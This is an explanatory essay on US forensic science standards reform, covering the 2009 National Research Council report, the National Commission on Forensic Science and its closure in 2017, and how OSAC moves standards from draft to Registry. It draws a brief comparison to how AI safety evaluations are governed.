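# What US forensic science reform teaches about building standards bodies for AI evaluation

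## What was wrong with forensic science in 2009, and what would a standards body have to do?

Forensic science is the use of scientific and technical methods to examine physical evidence for the courts. Examiners compare fingerprints, bullets and hairs, identify drugs, analyse DNA and work out how fires started. Most US crime laboratories belong to police departments or other law enforcement agencies, and examiners often present their findings to juries as expert witnesses. Jurors can rarely check this testimony, so they depend on the method being sound and on the examiner having followed it. Standards are meant to help with both. A standard is a written document that sets out how a task must or should be done, so that other people can check the work against it.

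The modern argument about forensic standards starts from *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by the National Research Council. The Council is the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars that advises the federal government. The Justice Department paid for the study. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician at Brown University, chaired the seventeen-member committee that wrote it. Its members included the director of Virginia's Department of Forensic Science and two medical examiners, as well as lawyers, chemists and statisticians.

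### What the committee found

Some forensic methods come from ordinary laboratory science. A DNA analyst in 2009 generally compared two samples at 13 fixed segments, and population studies let scientists calculate how often two different people would match at all 13. In pattern comparison, which lacks that scientific basis, an examiner looks at two marks, such as a smudged print from a window and a suspect's inked print, and decides from experience whether the same finger made both.

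Fingerprint examiners used a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification). The examiner judged whether the crime-scene print had enough detail to use, looked for corresponding features in the two prints, and decided whether they matched well enough to call an identification. A second examiner then repeated the comparison, sometimes already knowing the first one's answer. Nobody set in advance which features to compare, and American examiners deliberately kept the threshold for an identification subjective. The National Research Council committee cited experiments by the psychologist Itiel Dror in which experienced examiners contradicted their own earlier conclusions when they were given the same prints again in a different context.

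Examiners often argued that their matches were reliable because fingerprints are unique. The committee accepted that some evidence supports uniqueness, but said uniqueness is not enough to make a match reliable. Two people's prints can differ and still be too alike to tell apart, and a single finger leaves a different impression each time it touches something. The committee thought it plausible that a careful comparison could work, but it rejected some examiners' claim that the method had an error rate of zero as scientifically implausible.

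The criterion for matching bullets and cartridge cases was "sufficient agreement". The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners defined this as agreement closer than the best ever seen between marks from different tools, and consistent with the agreement seen between marks from the same tool. The association did not specify how to measure either half of that definition, so examiners relied on their own experience. For bite marks, the committee had received no evidence of a scientific basis for identifying one person to the exclusion of all others.

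For most of these disciplines, no one knew how often examiners were wrong. Hair comparison was an exception. FBI researchers ran DNA tests on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated under the microscope and found that 9 pairs came from different sources. That is about 11 percent, although the committee's text gives 12.5. The share of mistaken associations would change with the proportion of truly different hairs in the set of cases, so it is not a general error rate for the method. Routine testing of examiners could not provide error rates either. In a 2002 census, only 26 percent of the laboratories that tested their staff's proficiency used blind tests, in which the examiner believes the sample comes from a real case.

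The committee also objected to laboratories being part of police departments. A laboratory director who reports to a police chief competes with detectives for money and does not set the laboratory's priorities. Examiners in these laboratories face a general risk of bias, and the committee called for research on how much knowing the suspect's background or the investigator's theory changes an examiner's conclusions.

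Testimony made matters worse, because examiners told juries that two items were a "match", or that one was "consistent with" the other, when the disciplines had never agreed what these words meant. Most written reports left out the method and any measure of uncertainty. The law professor Jennifer Mnookin, whom the National Research Council committee quoted at length, observed that fingerprint examiners typically claimed absolute certainty, and argued that the research did not justify this.

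Little prevented forensic laboratories from doing bad work. Only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes that a laboratory meets stated requirements. Several people told the committee, with slight exaggeration, that nearly anyone with a garage and some capital could open a forensic laboratory. Investigators had found untrained staff, misleading statistics and "drylabbing" (inventing results for tests that nobody ran) in the Houston police department's laboratory.

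### What the committee recommended

The committee's central proposal was a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, independent of the Justice Department. That department runs the FBI Laboratory and prosecutes federal crimes, so it has a stake in what forensic evidence is taken to prove. According to *Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan, 2020), the committee wanted the institute to "establish and enforce best practices". It also wanted the institute to set the standards for mandatory accreditation of laboratories, which assesses their management and methods, and for mandatory certification of examiners, which tests individual competence.

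Accreditation was already common in the larger laboratories. Of 351 publicly funded crime laboratories in a 2005 census, 78 percent were accredited by a single body, the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors/Laboratory Accreditation Board. But two thirds of fingerprint analysis took place outside crime laboratories. Mandatory accreditation would have mattered most for the police identification units that did much of this analysis, because they took no part in accreditation.

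The National Research Council committee also proposed that Congress give the institute money to help states and cities remove every public laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. The institute would set standard terms for testimony, write model laboratory reports, and fund research on accuracy and bias.

The committee described the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a 1988 federal law regulating medical laboratories, as an example of a strong system. The law covers about 189,000 laboratories and other testing sites. Inspectors visit every two years. A laboratory that fails can lose its certificate, and without one it cannot collect payments from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. The government can sue to stop dangerous testing, courts can fine or imprison deliberate violators, and the health department publishes a yearly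 list of the laboratories it has punished.

Congress never created the institute. Instead, the executive branch set up two weaker bodies. The National Commission on Forensic Science advised the Justice Department from 2013 to 2017. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has run the other body, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), since 2014.

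### Who set the standards before 2009

Until then most guidance had come from the Scientific Working Groups, committees of specialists supported by the FBI and a few other agencies. These groups were modeled on one for DNA analysis. In November 1988 the FBI Laboratory hosted 31 scientists from 16 forensic laboratories in the United States and Canada, most of whom were validating the new technique. Validation means testing a method on cases with known answers to learn how well it works and within what limits. The scientists wanted to share protocols and agree on guidelines. The first guidelines appeared the following year, according to a history published by the group's successor, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM).

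The FBI extended the idea to other disciplines in the 1990s. By 2009 its laboratory sponsored eleven groups, on subjects from firearms to detection dogs, and the Drug Enforcement Administration supported another on seized drugs. The chair of each group chose its members. Most groups drew on both public and private organizations. The fingerprint group could have up to 40 members and had included academics and people from foreign agencies. *Recent Activities in the United States* (Butler, 2014), by a NIST scientist, describes a DNA group of about 50 scientists, of whom 20 to 25 typically had a vote while the rest attended as guests.

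The groups did have procedures. The drugs group, for example, released each draft for at least 60 days of public comment. Approval then required a quorum of three quarters of its core committee and the votes of two thirds of the members present. But the rules put no check on who was chosen to vote, so a chair could fill the seats with people who already used and believed in the method.

Some of the groups' work reflects that. The hair comparison group told examiners in its guidelines not to use probabilities or population statistics to interpret results, because it considered the necessary databases impractical to build. The firearms group's website offered an "admissibility resource kit" of arguments for persuading judges to admit firearms testimony. The National Research Council committee still credited the groups with improving practice despite having few resources, but complained that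 some guidelines were too loose to produce consistent work and that none had the force of law.

DNA was again the exception. A 1994 statute led to quality standards for every DNA laboratory receiving federal funds. The standards required an audit every other year and two external proficiency tests a year for each examiner.

### From draft to courtroom

A US forensic standard now goes through several groups before a judge hears of it. Specialists write the first draft, usually within OSAC, which absorbed all the working groups except the DNA one, according to the National Institute of Justice.

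The draft then goes to a standards developing organization (SDO), a body that publishes standards under formal rules, such as ASTM International or the Academy Standards Board, which the American Academy of Forensic Sciences founded in 2015. The Board follows the requirements of the American National Standards Institute, a private organization that approves national standards. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) lists these as "openness, balance, lack of dominance, due process, and consensus". In practice, a committee with members from different interests votes on the text, outsiders can comment, and the committee has to deal with objections before it publishes. OSAC may then add the standard to its Registry, a public list of standards that it recommends to laboratories. For example, OSAC wrote the early versions of two standards on bloodstain analysis, the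 Board developed and published them in 2019, and comments were then invited on whether they belonged on the Registry.

Publishing a standard does not oblige any laboratory to use it. A laboratory adopts a standard by writing it into its own procedures and, if the standard concerns a new method, validating that method before using it on real cases. Jin and colleagues follow one such standard, ASB 018, which governs software for interpreting DNA mixtures. The software's developer tests it first. Each laboratory then runs its own study and uses the results to define which samples it can handle acceptably, for example mixtures with no more than a certain number of contributors.

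Accreditors assess forensic laboratories mainly against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of every kind. It requires a laboratory to validate and document its methods but leaves the details of a fingerprint or firearms comparison to the laboratory. In 2009, according to the National Research Council, laboratories wrote their own protocols, and whether these matched the working groups' guidelines depended on the individual examiners. The main accreditor also had close ties to the laboratories it inspected. The directors of accredited laboratories elected its board, and every inspector had to work in an accredited laboratory. When NIST planned OSAC, it nonetheless named accreditors, together with the standards developers, as the source of the new standards' "enforcement potential".

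The last step is in court, where federal judges and many state judges apply the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge must be satisfied that the testimony is relevant to the case and that the method behind it is scientifically valid. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it produces errors, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it, but no single answer is decisive.

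A published standard carries weight in court because judges ask about standards when deciding whether to admit evidence. In *United States v. Anderson*, one of the cases that Jin and colleagues cite, the court found that a DNA program complied with the relevant standards and counted this "in favor of admissibility". In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, two other federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested in its validation study. Morrison and colleagues worry that a judge may check only that a standard exists, without asking what it requires.

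### Enforceable, captured, politically durable

Any body that took over from the working groups faced three difficulties, and each suggests a test for the bodies that followed.

A standard is enforceable if someone other than the party it binds can impose a consequence for breaching it. Showing this requires naming who can act and what penalty they can impose, and preferably a case in which they imposed it. The medical laboratory rules clearly meet this definition, but the working groups' guidelines don't, because each laboratory or agency decided for itself whether to follow them. Courts are harder to classify. A judge who excludes evidence over a breach is imposing a consequence, but a ruling like *Anderson*, where compliance helped the prosecution, gives little idea of what would have happened without compliance.

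A standards body is captured when its output serves those it is meant to check rather than its stated purpose. Capture differs from practitioner dominance, where the people who do or manage the work hold enough votes or posts to decide what a standard requires. A membership list is enough to show dominance, but evidence of capture has to come from what the body produces, such as standards that every laboratory already met on the day of publication, or demanding clauses that were dropped between drafts after laboratories complained. Morrison and colleagues offer evidence of this kind when they describe "vacuous" standards, which are so undemanding that a laboratory can comply and still produce invalid results. They suspect that some were written to protect existing practice, but say the effect is the same either way. It would be evidence against capture if practitioners adopted a rule that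 their own laboratories would struggle to meet. By this measure, the hair guideline suggests capture but doesn't prove it, because the databases it dismissed did not exist.

Political durability is a body's ability to keep its mandate, staff, budget and freedom to publish when the government changes or is displeased with it. Some of the evidence is legal, such as whether the body rests on a statute, on a charter that lapses unless renewed, or on an agency's goodwill. How the body fared after publishing something unwelcome is better evidence. The working groups lasted about two decades on federal money, but survival alone is weaker evidence, because a body that seldom embarrasses its sponsor may never have its security tested.

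### Why people compare AI safety evaluation

AI safety evaluation tests an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or how easily a user can talk it into giving instructions for a weapon. The companies that build the systems do much of this testing, and they have largely decided for themselves which tests to run and what result should delay a release. Forensic practitioners have also largely written their own rules, and this resemblance draws most people to the comparison. Jin and colleagues make the link directly. They treat a forensic laboratory's validation study as a kind of audit, and they chose the DNA software standard as a case study partly because audits of algorithms in hiring, health care and social services work in a similar way. They worry about "audit washing", in which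 a weak audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

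## Why was there no independent agency, and why was the Commission closed in 2017?

The National Research Council committee wanted a federal forensic science agency outside the Justice Department, and only Congress could create one. Two senators wrote bills in response, but neither would have created the agency the committee had described.

### Two bills that failed

In January 2011, Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Criminal Justice and Forensic Science Reform Act, which would have created an Office of Forensic Science. According to the summary on ProPublica's page for the bill, the office's director was to "establish, implement, and enforce" standards for accrediting laboratories and certifying examiners. A board with a majority of scientists would have worked alongside the director. These were strong powers, but the bill put the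 office inside the Justice Department, under the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official.

That choice divided supporters of reform. The American Statistical Association (2011) thanked Leahy for proposing an office but objected to placing it in the Justice Department. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had asked in 2010 for an agency independent of both police and prosecutors. Leahy (2012) told a hearing that reform had to draw on people who work in criminal justice, and that the Justice Department was "best positioned to play this central role". He looked to NIST and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, for scientific independence.

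Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate's commerce and science committee, offered a different bill in July 2012. NIST would develop the standards, and an office at the National Science Foundation would coordinate research. The Attorney General would apply the standards in federal laboratories and press other laboratories to adopt them by making adoption a condition of federal grants or of inclusion in national databases. Exclusion from the databases would have been a real penalty, since laboratories use them to look for suspects.

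Rockefeller's bill created no new agency. According to the American Statistical Association's *Senate Science Committee Chair Introduces Bill to Advance Forensic Science Reform* (2012), this was because his committee, writing eighteen months after Leahy, saw that the fiscal and political climate ruled one out.

Leahy's bill never came to a vote. LegiScan's *US SB132* page shows no cosponsors and no action after the day he introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the committee he chaired. Both senators' proposals came back in the next Congress and failed again, according to *The National Commission on Forensic Science* (Epstein, 2018), an account by a law professor who served on the Commission.

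No vote was held, so there is no list of opponents. The dispute over the Justice Department can't be the whole explanation, because Rockefeller's bill would have put NIST in charge of the standards and it failed too. A shortage of money and a reluctance to create new federal bodies would explain both failures, but the only evidence for this is one supporter's impression of the mood in Congress.

### An advisory body with a two-year life

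The executive branch went ahead without Congress. In February 2013 the Justice Department and NIST announced a partnership, and their memorandum of understanding provided for the Commission, which would advise on policy, and OSAC, which would work on technical standards. In *Comment Of Senator Patrick Leahy On Department Of Justice Announcement*, Leahy (2013) noted the partnership's "striking similarities" to his own proposal, called it a first step and said he would keep working for a law.

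The Commission had a much weaker legal basis than a law of its own would have given it. The Attorney General set it up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 statute on panels of outside advisers, which end after two years unless the government renews them.

The Department of Justice's *Charter* for the Commission, in its April 2015 version, shows how closely the department controlled it. The Commission could only make recommendations, and it reported to the Attorney General, who directed its work through the Deputy Attorney General, chose its roughly 30 members after consulting the director of NIST, and had to approve any subcommittee. A Justice Department employee called every meeting, wrote every agenda and could adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The budget was about $1 million a year, including three staff positions. No clause obliged the Attorney General to respond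 to a recommendation, though in December 2015 the department promised to do so within two meetings whenever possible.

The Deputy Attorney General and the director of NIST co-chaired the National Commission on Forensic Science, which first met in February 2014. Its closing report, *Reflecting Back—Looking Toward the Future* (2017), lists 29 ordinary members besides the chairs and vice-chairs. Going by their posts, seven ran or worked in forensic laboratories and seven were academic scientists. The others were three prosecutors, three judges, two law professors, two lawyers from defense organizations, a police chief, a sheriff, a coroner, a medical examiner and a victims' advocate. Eight more people sat ex officio, most from federal agencies.

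Practitioners therefore did not dominate the Commission. The laboratory members, the police, the prosecutors and the two death investigators together had only 14 of the 29 ordinary votes. That was enough to block a document, though, because adopting one required a two-thirds majority. Epstein thinks the choice of members was subversive, whether or not anyone intended it. The laboratory members were mostly managers, and specialists in comparing fingerprints, bullets and other patterns were largely absent. Those specialists had been used to defining their own disciplines, which chemists, physicists and a statistician were now judging.

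The first year went slowly. A subcommittee proposed a definition of "forensic science service providers", and one commissioner abstained because some of the disciplines did not yet qualify as "science". The Commission did not settle on a definition until its sixth meeting, in May 2015. That definition covered "scientific or technical practices", which left open whether a given discipline was scientific.

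### Judge Rakoff resigns and returns

By then the Commission had already had its only open dispute with the Justice Department. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, co-chaired the subcommittee on reports and testimony. In January 2015 the subcommittee was about to present a draft on pretrial discovery, in which each side shows the other its evidence. The draft favoured giving defendants more information about forensic experts' data and methods than the federal rules required.

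On the evening of January 27, two days before the meeting, Rakoff learned by telephone that the Deputy Attorney General had ruled the subject outside the Commission's scope, so the Commission could neither report on it nor discuss it. Rakoff resigned the next day. *A bump in road for national commission* (2015), a post by the legal scholar David Kaye, reproduces Rakoff's resignation letter, in which he accused the Justice Department of placing "strategic advantage over a search for the truth".

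A department spokeswoman quoted in JD Journal called the dispute "a basic disagreement about the scope of the commission's work" and said that federal prosecutors already followed many of the proposals. The argument about scope was weak. Under its charter, the Commission was to develop guidance on "the intersection of forensic science and the courtroom". Paul Giannelli, the law professor who drafted the disputed document, told the other commissioners that the department had not objected to any of its roughly seven versions, and that a Justice Department liaison's original written instructions had listed discovery as a subject to consider.

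Sally Yates, who had just taken over as Deputy Attorney General, withdrew the department's ruling within days, and Rakoff was back as co-chair by the spring meeting. The Commission adopted its view on discovery that August and a formal recommendation in June 2016. In January 2017 Yates told federal prosecutors to give the defense a detailed summary of an expert's opinions and access to the expert's case record.

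This time the Commission kept the disputed subject on its agenda and changed the department's policy. But no rule protected it, and the charter left the department in control of the agenda both before and after the dispute. The outcome changed because a federal judge, who has a job for life and could offend the department at little risk, resigned publicly. A government laboratory director would probably have risked much more by protesting. The protest also worked only because the department's leaders were willing to reverse themselves to end the embarrassment.

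This happened under President Obama, so resistance to the Commission began before the next administration. A rule that gives defendants more material to challenge the department's experts makes its prosecutors' job harder whichever party is in power.

### What the Attorney General did with the advice

The Commission adopted 43 documents. Twenty were recommendations, which asked the Attorney General to act, and 23 were "views", which set out the Commission's opinion for others to follow if they chose. It published every draft for 30 days of comment and received more than 600 written responses.

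The Attorney General did not formally reject any of the 20 recommendations. Fourteen received answers, ranging from new policy to a promise to pass the idea on. The Commission's first recommendation, in August 2014, was for a national survey of who does forensic work. The Justice Department accepted it within two weeks, but nobody had completed the survey when the Commission closed.

The Commission's largest success was on accreditation. In April 2015 it recommended that every forensic laboratory become accredited. Seven months later the department ordered its own laboratories, except those handling digital evidence, to obtain and keep accreditation. It also told its prosecutors to use accredited laboratories when practicable and said it would use grants to encourage other laboratories to become accredited. Andrew Goldsmith, a senior department official, told the Commission in 2017 that no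 recommendation had mattered more to forensic practice, and that he had heard it was moving laboratories towards accreditation.

The department also restricted use of the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". Experts had used it for years to introduce their conclusions, and some courts expected it. In March 2016 the Commission advised that the department's employees should stop using it. In September the Attorney General told the department's laboratories to make sure their examiners were not using it in reports or testimony, and told prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it.

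The department adopted weaker versions of other recommendations. The Commission had drafted a code of professional responsibility that called for laboratories to make reasonable efforts to tell everyone affected, including victims and defendants, when they found a serious error in an earlier report. The code the department adopted in 2016, as Epstein recounts, narrowed this duty to telling prosecutors, so a convicted person would hear of the mistake only if a prosecutor passed it on. The Commission also wanted examiners to discuss their reports fully with either side on request. The department's version allowed such discussions with defense counsel only where "law and agency practice" permitted.

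Six recommendations, including some of the most demanding, never received an answer. One would have required the department's laboratories to take part in rigorous proficiency tests within three years. Another was for written policies on how examiners document and report their work. A third, from September 2016, was for NIST to set up a unit to evaluate forensic methods and publish the results. OSAC's leaders would then have put forward standards only for methods that had passed, which would have added a scientific check between the drafting of standards and their use in laboratories.

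Goldsmith blamed the delay on the change of government. The Senate had not yet confirmed a new Deputy Attorney General, so nobody could approve the responses. He said the department had answered every earlier recommendation on time. Even so, the department could block a recommendation by not answering it, because the charter set no deadline and the Commission had nobody to appeal to.

The advice that the department accepted also had limited reach, because the department's policies did not bind the state and local laboratories that do most of the country's forensic work. Some laboratory directors adopted recommendations voluntarily, and the department rewrote two grant programmes to support accreditation. Courts paid the Commission little attention. When Epstein searched a database of reported decisions in June 2017, he found only one that mentioned it, in a passage about an expert witness's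 credentials.

The Commission's advice was enforceable only where the Attorney General turned it into an order to Justice Department employees. Dean Gialamas, a commissioner from the Los Angeles County sheriff's department, praised the Commission for bringing people together but told Physics Today that forensic science needed "an entity that has teeth" (*US government ends forensic science commission*, 2017).

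### The last meeting

The Commission's thirteenth meeting opened on April 10, 2017. Jeff Sessions, a former prosecutor and senator, had become Attorney General two months earlier. Goldsmith announced that Sessions would not renew the charter, which was due to expire on April 23.

The week before, six of the Commission's research scientists had written to Sessions and the acting director of NIST, asking them to renew the Commission and keep a strong group of researchers on it. *Department of Justice to End National Commission on Forensic Science* (Costakes, 2017) quotes their warning that treating forensic practitioners as the whole of the relevant scientific community would be "a disservice to that field and to the criminal justice system".

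The commissioners then voted on their last two drafts, both of them views. One set out the minimum contents of a forensic report and case file. The other supported using statistics to express how uncertain a forensic result is. *Meeting #13* (National Commission on Forensic Science, 2017) lists everyone who voted against them. The draft on reports got 18 votes out of 30, two short of the required two thirds, with 11 against and one abstention. Ten of the 11 opponents came from laboratories, police forces, prosecutors' offices or death investigation. The draft on statistics lost by 15 votes to 14, with one abstention. Its opponents included a judge and a victims' advocate.

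The Commission had its own limits, apart from the Attorney General's decision. Most members wanted minimum contents for forensic reports, but a minority drawn largely from people who write or rely on such reports was able to block this. It isn't clear from the votes why they objected. Some may have disliked the wording or thought the drafts premature.

Prosecutors welcomed the closure. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents state and local prosecutors, complained that the defense community had dominated the Commission and that state and local practitioners had too few seats. It also said the Commission had produced nothing significant. It wanted an Office of Forensic Science inside the Justice Department instead. The association's chairman, Bill Fitzpatrick, said such an office should consist mostly of scientists (Legal News, 2017).

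The roster does not support the charge that the defense side dominated the Commission. Two of the 29 ordinary members worked for defense organizations, and three were prosecutors. Counting both law professors on the defense side would bring its total only to four. The complaint that the Commission had too few practitioners is better supported. Only four of the seven laboratory members came from state or local agencies, and the speaker for the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the field's main professional society, also made this complaint to the Commission.

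The laboratories' own representatives did not applaud the closure. The president of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors told the Commission's final meeting that his group supported its work and hoped to go on contributing to its mission. The International Association for Identification, whose members include fingerprint examiners, also supported that mission but backed a federal Office of Forensic Science as well.

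### What replaced it

Sessions moved the work inside the department. A new forensic science subcommittee would draw up a strategy as part of his Task Force on Crime Reduction and Public Safety, whose leading members were the heads of the FBI and three other law enforcement agencies. The subcommittee would include prosecutors, police and laboratory representatives, but no independent scientists. The department also promised a study of laboratories' workloads and backlogs, a period of public comment, and a senior adviser on forensic science. Later that year it appointed Ted Hunt as the adviser. Hunt was a Missouri prosecutor who had sat on the Commission and voted against both of its last drafts.

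Two projects on testimony were already under way in the department, and both stalled. They followed the FBI's acknowledgment in 2015 of errors in at least 90 percent of the cases it reviewed in which its examiners had given evidence about hair comparisons, according to *Attorney General Sessions Moves Against the Independence and Integrity of Forensic Science* (2017), a statement by NACDL, the defense lawyers' association. The first project was to check whether FBI experts in other disciplines had also overstated their findings. The second was to write rules on what the department's examiners could say, called Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports. Goldsmith said in April that the department was considering where both projects would fit, while the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reported that the department had suspended them.

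The department eventually issued the uniform language, first for fingerprint examiners in February 2018 and later for other disciplines. Each document lists the conclusions an examiner may give and the claims they may not make. A fingerprint examiner may still testify that two prints came from the same source, but may not say that the comparison rules out every other person in the world or that the method has an error rate of zero. The examiner also may not say that the conclusion holds to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires that phrase.

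These rules dealt with some of the worst practices that the National Research Council committee had described, and they continued a change that the Commission had asked for. As an employer, the department can also discipline examiners who break the rules, which the Commission could not do. But the rules cover only the department's own examiners, and the department can rewrite them at any time. They also let fingerprint examiners state conclusions without statistics, a practice that the Commission had tried to change in its last draft.

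### Hostility or an expiry date?

Many of the Commission's supporters saw the closure as a political act. S. James Gates, a physicist and commissioner, said it was not at all surprising given the administration's record on science. In an Associated Press report, *Sessions says Justice Department will end forensic science commission*, Gurman (2017) described the closure as another way Sessions was moving away from predecessors who had pushed for changes in forensic science.

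Kaye (2017), in *The Justice Department's Explanation for the End of the National Commission*, saw less drama in the closure and considered it entirely predictable. Kaye, who had served on Rakoff's subcommittee and was not hostile to the Commission, pointed out that everyone at the final meeting knew it was never meant to be permanent. Its charter ran for two years, one Attorney General had renewed it once, and any administration would have had to decide by April 23 whether to renew it again.

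Kaye is right about the date, but the deadline does not explain the decision, because Attorney General Eric Holder faced the same deadline in 2015 and renewed the charter. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Charter Renewal and Solicitation of Applications for Additional Commission Membership* (2015) records his finding that the Commission was "necessary and in the public interest". The renewed charter said the Commission would need an "indefinite" amount of time. When Stephen Fienberg, its only statistician, died in December 2016, officials called for applicants to succeed him, according to the American Statistical Association (2017), which suggests that they expected the Commission to continue. The Commission also left a long list of unfinished work, including digital evidence and access to the source code of forensic software.

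Kaye noted that the department gave no specific reasons for letting the charter lapse. Goldsmith said that a new administration had to "re-evaluate and realign resources" around its own priorities, and he named violent crime as the main one. The Commission cost only about $1 million a year, so saving money is an unlikely motive. Sessions could have let it expire and still put outside scientists on the new subcommittee and continued the review of past FBI testimony. The decisions to leave them out and halt the review are the best evidence that the new leadership did not want independent scientists judging the department's evidence.

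The Justice Department was not hostile to all forensic reform. Under both administrations, it accepted advice that improved its laboratories but resisted outsiders whose conclusions could weaken its cases. Goldsmith praised the policies on accreditation and discovery and expected the discovery policy to last. The department also kept supporting OSAC, which came from the same 2013 agreement as the Commission but belonged to NIST. Earlier, the Obama administration had tried to keep discovery off the Commission's agenda, and Kaye recalls that it rejected much of a critical report on forensic methods by the president's science advisers in 2016.

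The Commission's design made an ending like this likely. It depended on the consent of the department whose evidence it was examining, and that consent had to be renewed every two years. An Attorney General who disliked the Commission could simply let its charter expire, without defending a decision before Congress or even giving a reason. An Attorney General with Holder's views would probably have renewed the charter in 2017, so Sessions was responsible for the timing, and also for the absence of independent scientists from what came next.

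On March 28, 2017, less than two weeks before the closure was announced, the defense lawyers' association asked Congress to give the Commission its own funding, and either to separate it from the Justice Department or to ensure that law enforcement did not have exclusive control of it. *The Uncertain Future of Forensic Science* (Mnookin, 2018) later called for a new national body that included research scientists alongside the other interested groups, placed where neither practitioners nor courtroom advocates could capture it. A statute would have made the Commission harder to close, because an Attorney General could not simply have let it lapse, but Congress could still have cut its budget or repealed the law.

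## How does OSAC produce a standard, and who has to follow it?

OSAC came out of the same 2013 agreement as the Commission but is still running. It cannot require laboratories to use the standards on its Registry.

When NIST presented its plan for OSAC to the Commission in February 2014, it listed criticisms of the old working groups by Harry Edwards, the judge who had co-chaired the 2009 committee (NIST, 2014). Edwards said the groups needed regular funding, criteria for membership, "specific, enforceable standards", a mandate for the field to follow them, and a way to measure the effect of their work. OSAC eventually got regular funding but never got the mandate, and it measures its effect on laboratories mainly through a voluntary survey.

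Subcommittees draft standards, each in one discipline or a few related ones. They belong to larger scientific area committees, such as the one for trace evidence (such as fibers, paint and glass). The Forensic Science Standards Board governs OSAC, and a program office at NIST administers it. In 2017 OSAC had more than 540 committee members from 49 states, according to a NIST budget document quoted in the American Statistical Association's *Administration proposes major cuts to forensic science research and reform programs* (2017).

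### One standard from draft to Registry

Forensic fiber examiners decide, for example, whether fibers found on a victim's clothes could have come from a suspect's jacket. In March 2022, OSAC opened a draft guide to this work for public comment (OSAC, 2022). NIST also appointed eight reviewers, who worked for six months. *Scientific & Technical Review Panel Final Report for OSAC 2022-S-0019* (Green, Ausdemore and colleagues, 2022) presented their conclusions that October. Five of the reviewers worked for the FBI Laboratory, police agencies or a county crime laboratory, two came from universities, and one came from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

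The draft set minimum equipment for each task. To identify a fiber, an examiner needed a stereomicroscope, a light microscope and a polarized light microscope. To compare two fibers, the examiner also needed a comparison microscope and one colour-comparison technique of their choice. The draft described at least ten more techniques as options.

The reviewers approved of the draft but went through it closely. At their suggestion, the subcommittee had added round colorless polyester to a list of fibers too common to be strong evidence. The reviewers later asked the subcommittee to remove it, because polyester fibers vary more than cotton ones and turn up less often.

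They also suggested that examiners who run the instruments could work without knowing certain facts that might bias them. Not all the reviewers agreed that this was practical or desirable, and the subcommittee replied that some laboratories lacked the resources for it. The panel accepted this answer but noted that a shortage of resources had ruled out "what might be a useful procedure". The laboratories with the least money had therefore limited what the guide would recommend to every laboratory, even though none would have to follow it.

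OSAC put the draft on the Registry on April 4, 2023, according to NIST's *OSAC 2022-S-0019 Standard Guide for Forensic Examination of Fibers*. ASTM International then took about two and a half years to put it through its own procedure. NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025) listed ASTM's version among the new publications of September to November 2025. OSAC replaced its draft with that version on July 7, 2026, according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026). On the same day, OSAC listed an ASTM guide on interpreting and reporting comparisons of trace materials, a subject the fiber draft had left to a separate document.

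The fiber guide took four years and four months to go from public comment to its final listing on the Registry, not counting the time the subcommittee spent writing it. ASTM's stage took more than half of that time. OSAC then took at least seven months to list the standard, which had started as its own draft.

A standard on training firearms examiners took longer. The subcommittee's draft, OSAC's *Requirements and Recommendations for a Firearm and Toolmark Examiner Training Program*, dates from January 2021. The Academy Standards Board published its version in 2025, and that version was on the Registry by November 2026, nearly six years after the draft.

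### Proposed and published standards

The Registry holds two kinds of document, so laboratories did not have to wait four years for a fiber guide. The first kind, an "OSAC Proposed Standard", is a draft that OSAC has written and reviewed. NIST's *Registry Approval Process* encourages laboratories to use the draft while an SDO works on it, which "may take several years". The second kind, an SDO-published standard, has also gone through the SDO's comment period and vote. When the SDO publishes its version, OSAC reviews the text again and, if it approves, removes the old draft.

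A published standard therefore has wider agreement behind it, but it is no more binding than a proposed one. A laboratory that adopts a proposed standard takes a small risk, because the SDO may change the text and the laboratory would then have to revise its procedures. In November 2024, the Registry contained 147 published and 64 proposed standards (OSAC, 2024).

The Registry has included proposed standards only since a redesign took effect on October 1, 2020. Before then, OSAC drafted a standard but did its technical review only after an SDO had published it. Reviewers who found a mistake could object to listing the standard, but the published text stayed the same until the SDO revised it. The redesign moved technical review and public comment ahead of the SDO stage, when the subcommittee could still change the draft. It also cut the number of subcommittees from 25 to 22, according to CSAFE,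 a forensic statistics centre that works with NIST.

### The changes of October 2025

NIST's program office spent part of 2025 looking for ways to run OSAC more efficiently, and NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact* describes the resulting changes, which took effect on October 1. The Forensic Science Standards Board still makes policy and decides what every standard has to contain, but it no longer approves individual standards. A new nine-member Standards Review Panel has the final say on OSAC's own drafts, and the scientific area committees have the final say on standards that SDOs have published.

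The panel has a chair, four researchers or practitioners, and one expert each in statistics, law, quality assurance and human factors, which covers the ways that human judgement goes wrong. NIST's *Standards Review Panel* (2026) lists two researchers and two practitioners. The panel's nine members review drafts from every discipline, whereas the fiber guide had its own panel.

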